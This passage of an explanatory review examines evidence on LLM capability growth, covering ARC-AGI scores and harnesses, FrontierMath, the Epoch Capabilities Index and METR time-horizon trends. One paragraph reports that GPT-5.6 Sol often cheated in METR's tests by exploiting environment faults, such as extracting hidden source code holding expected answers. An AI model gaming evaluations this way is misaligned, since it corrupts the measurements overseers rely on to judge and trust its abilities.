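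Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the result. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could answer by guessing, without reasoning, and it still caught up with the trained model. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny. Programming problems are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base model caught up there too.

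Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 study from Nvidia, trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. The researchers reported that it beat its starting model at high k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. Longer training had reduced coverage in Yue's experiment, so the difference presumably comes from the wider mix of tasks or the measures to vary its answers. Yue and colleagues say their results apply to current methods, and they call for better exploration.

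Even tasks that the base model never solves are an imperfect test of whether training teaches new skills. There is no observed success for training to make more frequent, but the model may already get each step right some of the time. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero even with 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

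### New skills or better use of old ones

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes between learning new skills and performing existing basic steps, or "primitives", more reliably. It describes how researchers now use artificial tasks to separate individual skills from the ability to combine them. One such task is Countdown, in which a player uses arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target number. The distinction matters more for forecasting how far training can go than for users, who only need the task done. If training only makes existing steps more reliable, it can help a model complete longer tasks, but it can't teach the model new kinds of steps.

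Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied training that rewards only the final answer. They proved that a model can efficiently learn a combination of steps when getting an intermediate step right gives it a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on an inferior combination. For example, if a model guesses at random after the first step, getting that step right does not raise its expected reward, so training does not favour it. In some cases the quality of the base model decides whether the advantage exists. This fits Yue's view that the base model matters a great deal, but it does not mean that the base model sets a fixed limit on what training can achieve.

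If a model never completes a task, every attempt scores zero and training has no success to make more probable. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can get around this. The model with 50% accuracy per step would complete a two-step problem a quarter of the time, and practice on short problems could make longer ones achievable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that such training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

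A convincing test of general learning would have to distinguish improvement at individual steps from improvement at combining them. Researchers could measure how often a model gets each step right on its own, before and after training, and calculate how often it should complete a longer task if its errors were independent. They would then test it on combinations and lengths absent from its training. If the model succeeded at the calculated rate, that would show it can reuse its steps in new arrangements. A much higher rate would suggest that it had also learned something about the whole task, such as how to check its work or choose between methods.

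By this standard, the search network trained by Saparov and colleagues is the most likely to have learned a general procedure, because it worked on new kinds of graphs and the team could identify the method inside it. But it failed at lookaheads only slightly longer than those in its training. GPT-3's multiplication and the letter networks do not meet the standard. ProRL's gains on tasks with no earlier successes might meet it, but we can't tell from a higher pass@k alone whether the model learned a new method or became more reliable at an old one.

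## Tests designed to be unfamiliar or very hard

Outside researchers can't control what a leading model trains on, but they can write problems they expect to be unlike anything in its training data. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, which ordinary people can solve without preparation. AI systems did badly on each version at first and now do very well on all three. Researchers disagree on whether the models have become better at unfamiliar problems in general or developers have learned to prepare them for a known kind of test.

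### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

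Chollet argues that skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, copies the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings of play, this program could master any video game but would be useless at a game it had no recordings of. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

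Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 resembled the copying program because they needed training examples close to every situation they would face. More data would make more situations familiar without improving how the networks handled unfamiliar ones. On this view, an LLM that is improved only by training on more text should fail a test in which every problem has a new rule. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, but said that high scores on practised tasks could never show that they did.

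*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts it as one sign. Chollet presents his definition as useful rather than as the only valid one. The definition is also hard to apply to LLMs. A person and a model may both solve a puzzle after seeing three examples, but the model has also been trained on trillions of tokens, and no test can remove the effect of that training from its score.

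### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version, has about three worked examples and usually one test. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid into the second. Suppose that in one example a red square moves right until it touches a blue square, and in another the blue square is below and the red one moves down. If the blue square is on the left in the test grid, the solver should move the red square left until they touch. A solver that had only learned to move the red square four cells to the right would fail the test.

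The solver must choose the size of the answer grid and colour every cell correctly. There are 10^90 ways to colour a typical grid (9 by 10, with ten colours), so guessing is hopeless. Chollet limited the puzzles to ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They require no language or school knowledge.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, recounts the early results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making LLMs larger helped little, and even those of March 2026 did poorly when they answered without reasoning. Progress came from systems that adapt to each puzzle as they work. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts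 the network's parameters on a puzzle's examples before the network answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made large gains by reasoning at length. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Chollet's expectation was therefore right about pretraining alone, but wrong about LLMs in general if the term includes models trained to reason.

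ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but each puzzle requires combining several rules. People took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% in July 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer for choosing a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

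The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the test stops it. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so it measures how much experience of the game the AI needs, not how much computing power it uses.

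These are the scores that ARC Prize has recorded on private games with its standard set-up:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026, as rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Part of the jump comes from the scoring formula, because a model that halves its number of moves can quadruple its score. But a model has to finish levels to score, and the early models hardly finished any.

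The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every person can. It also set the baseline for each level using only the people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra's 62.7% is therefore probably better than an average person's score, though well below the baseline.

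### Why Astra has two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize also recorded a score of 99.9% for it, using the same network and private games but a different harness. The two harnesses differed mainly in what the model could remember.

In the standard harness, a model sees a record of past moves and any notes it wrote in its replies. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to work out the game again from the record. It also drops the oldest messages once the text passes 175,000 characters, so it keeps about 40 screens at most. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning between moves and replaces old text with a summary when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI had already shown in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a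 sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the cost of the whole run at each effort setting, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
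| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the adapter than at full effort in the standard harness. Memory mattered more than the amount of thinking before each move. Memory might also explain why the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. That harness keeps everything in the visible reply, so a model that can't reason privately may write its thoughts there and be able to read them again.

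Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only memory. The difference matters because some harnesses contain solutions. One harness, built at Duke University by developers who knew three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

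His rule is sensible. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is invalid because one score used the adapter and the other used the standard harness. Neither score measures the network alone, since even the standard harness supplies a record of past moves. The adapter only has to preserve what Astra learned during one game, so it doesn't give the model lasting memory.

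### Is a perfect score AGI?

At the launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the ARC-AGI-3 result as the most the test can measure. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the scores also do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

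ARC Prize had already said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet also said that spring that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, the rise from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September is real progress.

Astra at maximum effort in the adapter also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even on games they could solve. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes show that it did this partly by inventing a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record where objects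 were and plan several moves ahead.

### Very hard questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests advanced expertise rather than learning from scratch. Specialists wrote its research-level math problems for the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% of 50 problems when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

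Epoch had released the new set in June, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the errors can't explain the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would still have solved only about 9% of the valid ones. Models have since helped solve open research problems, whose answers can't have been in the training data.

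Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. Leading models scored below 10% at first, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. A test built this way starts with low scores whatever the models' general level, and the next models will probably score higher even if they are only slightly different.

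High scores on either test show that a system has expert knowledge and can reason with it. They are weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, since mathematicians and models both have long training that prepares them for such questions.

### Practising for the test

The private ARC puzzles should prevent a model from memorising answers, but they can't prevent practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms, repeating this until almost any private puzzle is close to one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose. It found signs of such practice when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the test, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta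 (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

The ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games and gave the private ones different mechanics. Developers can still build similar games, and because a program can easily check whether a player has won a level, these games suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The foundation says that reasoning models do well wherever they have enough background knowledge and success can be checked exactly, and its own test comes close to meeting both conditions.

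Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, gives some idea of how far the gains carry over to other games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern would be expected if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games of this type, though the results don't establish what the training data contained, and ARC's squared scores exaggerate the contrast. The Decoder gives no Witness results for Astra, so the doubt about Opus 5 may not apply to it.

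A system can also raise its score by spending more money while answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that ARC systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. The human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra needed fewer moves than people but much more money, so whether it is more efficient depends on whether the definition counts moves or money. A definition based on efficiency has to include cost, although cost is a weak objection in the long run because prices fall.

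### Repeated success on new tests

Skeptics can point out that models that did well on one version of ARC-AGI initially scored close to zero on the next. A system that had learned to handle novelty should do reasonably well on a new test straight away, as people do. Scores rose only after developers knew the format, which suggests that much of the learning happened during training rather than during the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that a test based on one type of abstract puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

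The low starting scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers of each new version looked for tasks that current models couldn't do. ARC-AGI-3's first harness also erased the models' reasoning after every move. A model's success is still meaningful after targeted training. Astra had to work out private games whose mechanics differed from the public ones, and it used fewer moves than the people who finished them. The copying program that Chollet imagined would need examples of nearly the same games to do that.

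The time from release to a very high score also fell, from more than five years for ARC-AGI-1 to about 16 months for ARC-AGI-2 and six months for ARC-AGI-3. Developers may now be quicker at preparing for tests, but if each success came only from narrow preparation, each new kind of task should take about as much work as the last. The record is good evidence that something carries over from one kind of task to the next, and that LLM-based systems can learn some new tasks from little experience. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn any task a person can, because all three versions use small grids with fixed rules.

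To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to write a secret test without looking for current models' weaknesses, then run it on models whose training ended before outsiders knew the format. They would also need to give people and models the same chance to remember what they had learned. ARC Prize is instead considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few untrained people could pass such tests, so a low score would no longer show that a model lacks something ordinary people have.

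## Trends in capability, task length and cost

A single test can track progress only briefly, because models soon reach the maximum score. To track it for longer, researchers either combine many tests into one scale or measure something with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both methods show steep growth over several years, and many people infer that abilities will keep rising with computing power and time until models reach AGI. The growth is real, but some of the best-known figures are much less precise than they look, and it is unclear how long the inputs driving the growth can keep increasing.

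### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates it with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, treats a model's score on a benchmark as depending on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

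predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one with 150 would score 50%, and one with 170 would score 88%. A fitting program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, but they can still be compared through a third model that shares tests with both.

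The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. On a given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Epoch's scores for the leading models of their time are:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
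| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Epoch's later estimate for the two years to September 2026 is 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16 points a year. The rate of progress rose in 2024 and has stayed roughly steady since.

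Anthropic's internal data show a second acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Part of the difference from Epoch's steady line arises because METR counted unreleased models, which Epoch can't test. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, without any change in the industry's best score.

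METR cautions that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. It also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time rather than arbitrary points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

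METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task several times, with tools, and passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

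p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet closely matched this example, with measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

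The horizon describes how difficult a task is for people. It has little to do with how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each solve some of them.

METR's current suite of 228 tasks gives these values:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
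| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

The values for models older than Opus 4.6 date from January 2026. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter.

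The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. METR (2026) calculated doubling times from models released up to the end of 2025. The last column shows when each rate would take the frontier from Opus 4.5's five hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
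| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, it was 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024.

Some of the speed may come from how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make growth since 2023 look faster than it was.

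The easy stretch can't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are both beyond it, and the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between them, doubling about every 113 days. That rate is based on two noisy measurements, though, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that determined the trend for most of 2025.

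### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating a model's 50% point requires tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite has few left. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR has human times for just five of those 31 and estimates for the rest. These limits explain the width of the interval for Opus 4.6. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) cites that interval as a reason to doubt that progress sped up in early 2026.

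The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimated horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve too shallow. A shallow curve also falls slowly as tasks get longer, and the data include no very long tasks to correct it, so it reaches 50% at too long a task length.

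Cheating makes horizon estimates more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

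Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) introduced a new version of the test on 20 November 2026. The new version adds tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement.

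### Ord's half-life model

A horizon at 50% success is of limited use to someone who needs a task done reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the constant error rate from the section on long tasks, with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then halves over each further stretch of length h, like a radioactive sample:

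p = 0.5^(t/h)

The 80% horizon should be h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h, where h is the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this pattern. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it could do half of the tasks that take a person about that long. That predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes, so the model failed one in five tasks of about that length.

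Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk change during a task. It amounts to

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's model. With k below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the start will probably finish. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower risk throughout, but k did not change with size. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the choice of k has these effects:

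| k | 80% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's original model) | 93 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (low end for AI models) | 44 minutes | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 20% |

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The measured 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48, which is closer to the human value than most models' k. But when Hamilton fitted Opus 4.5 directly, its k was similar to that of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspects noise in the data.

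The falling risk may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than agents getting better at correcting themselves as they work. Both analyses compare tasks of different lengths, and neither tracks an agent through a single task. Ord notes that a mixture would produce the same pattern even if the risk were constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success seems to depend more on what the task is than on how long it takes.

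Part of the gap may be an artifact of METR's shallow fitted curves, which lengthen its 50% horizons and shorten its 80% horizons. In the March analysis, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes. The ratio between them would be 0.29, which would again nearly fit Ord's original model.

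Either way, reliability comes later than the headline trend suggests. Under a constant risk and a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon. With k = 0.6, the delay would be over three years. Nobody can check this yet, because the tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon aren't available. In a January 2026 note, a METR researcher estimates that it would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

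### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Steady gains in ability have required exponentially growing inputs, because pretraining gives diminishing returns under the scaling law. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training runs with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Text may run short sooner. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Chinchilla trained on, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Since data and parameters should grow together, that stock would support about 40,000 times Chinchilla's compute, which is well below Epoch's figure of 10,000 times GPT-4's. Developers can train smaller networks on repeated or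 machine-written text, but simply adding more text and enlarging the network has a foreseeable limit.

Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because the model generates its own training examples, though mainly where a program can check them. Ord is sceptical about its returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models to estimate that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised scores on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times the training compute. Developers could afford such increases while this training was a small part of the total cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase is as expensive as building a much larger model. His figures come from early charts, and better methods could change them.

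Test-time compute has a different drawback in that it adds a cost to every use. Ord has also asked whether the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially along with their horizons. If each new record depends on spending more per task, growing budgets explain part of the trend in horizons, and agents might come to cost more per hour of human work they replace.

The price of a fixed level of language model performance seems to be falling quickly. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

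Both can be right, because the price studies track the cost of a fixed task, while Ord tracks the cost of the hardest task models can do at the time. Suppose the longest task models can do today takes a human one hour and costs $20. A year later, the longest is an eight-hour task that costs $400, or $50 per human hour. The cost per hour at the frontier has more than doubled, but if prices for fixed tasks fall tenfold a year, the one-hour task now costs $2, and the eight-hour task will cost $40 a year after that. As long as prices fall this fast, high costs only delay the use of a new ability by a year or two. They matter more to a forecast that depends on many copies of the best model working at once.

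The most recent evidence from inside an AI company is METR's report on Anthropic. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with wide uncertainty. METR saw no sign of a major limit in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

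### From measured tasks to all tasks

Even a perfect trend line describes only the tasks measured. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with these features. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers the tasks so contrived that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

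He goes too far, since many of the tasks take professionals hours and most older models failed them. But the length of the horizon clearly depends on the field. According to METR's January note, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models could do it, and METR's researcher doesn't know why.

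Selection also affects the comparison between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the time its tasks take humans predicted a model's success too weakly. This is sensible, because a time horizon would mean little for such a benchmark, but it means that METR looked for the trend only in fields where longer tasks are reliably harder for models.

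The November update describes two tasks outside those used to measure METR's trend. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests and are growing more slowly.

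Very long tasks differ from shorter ones in more than length, since most work that takes a person months involves other people. METR's suite has no tasks that involve other people. One argument is that a system with general intelligence would have no maximum task length, so the trend would have to become steeper than exponential at some point. The data can't show when, and in one well-known forecast, changing only this assumption moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can take over programming from 2028 to 2050.

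The trends also span several changes of method. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from pretraining alone, while much of later models' scores comes from reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. The ECI grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024. If that rate had continued, the leading model of September 2026 would have scored about 153 instead of 167, and new methods contributed even to that slower growth. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 also rose mainly because of new methods.

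The trends are therefore good evidence that AI companies keep finding ways to improve LLM-based systems, but much weaker evidence that scaling up the current architecture and training would be enough to reach general intelligence. A skeptic can accept every point on METR's chart and still expect that another invention will be necessary. But the distinction between scaling and invention is becoming harder to draw because, if METR is right about Anthropic, current models already do part of the work of finding the next method.

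## What models do in real research and paid work

Real jobs are often long and loosely specified, and deciding what counts as a good result is part of the work. By late 2026, AI systems had completed some very large projects in software and mathematics, where a program can check much of the result. They did worse at open-ended research, where they had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and it's often unclear how much help the models had from people.

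### AI research graded by the original authors

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI agents will soon do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online or in its training data, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

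They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas of language models are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each paper's question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented graphics chips and access to the web. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

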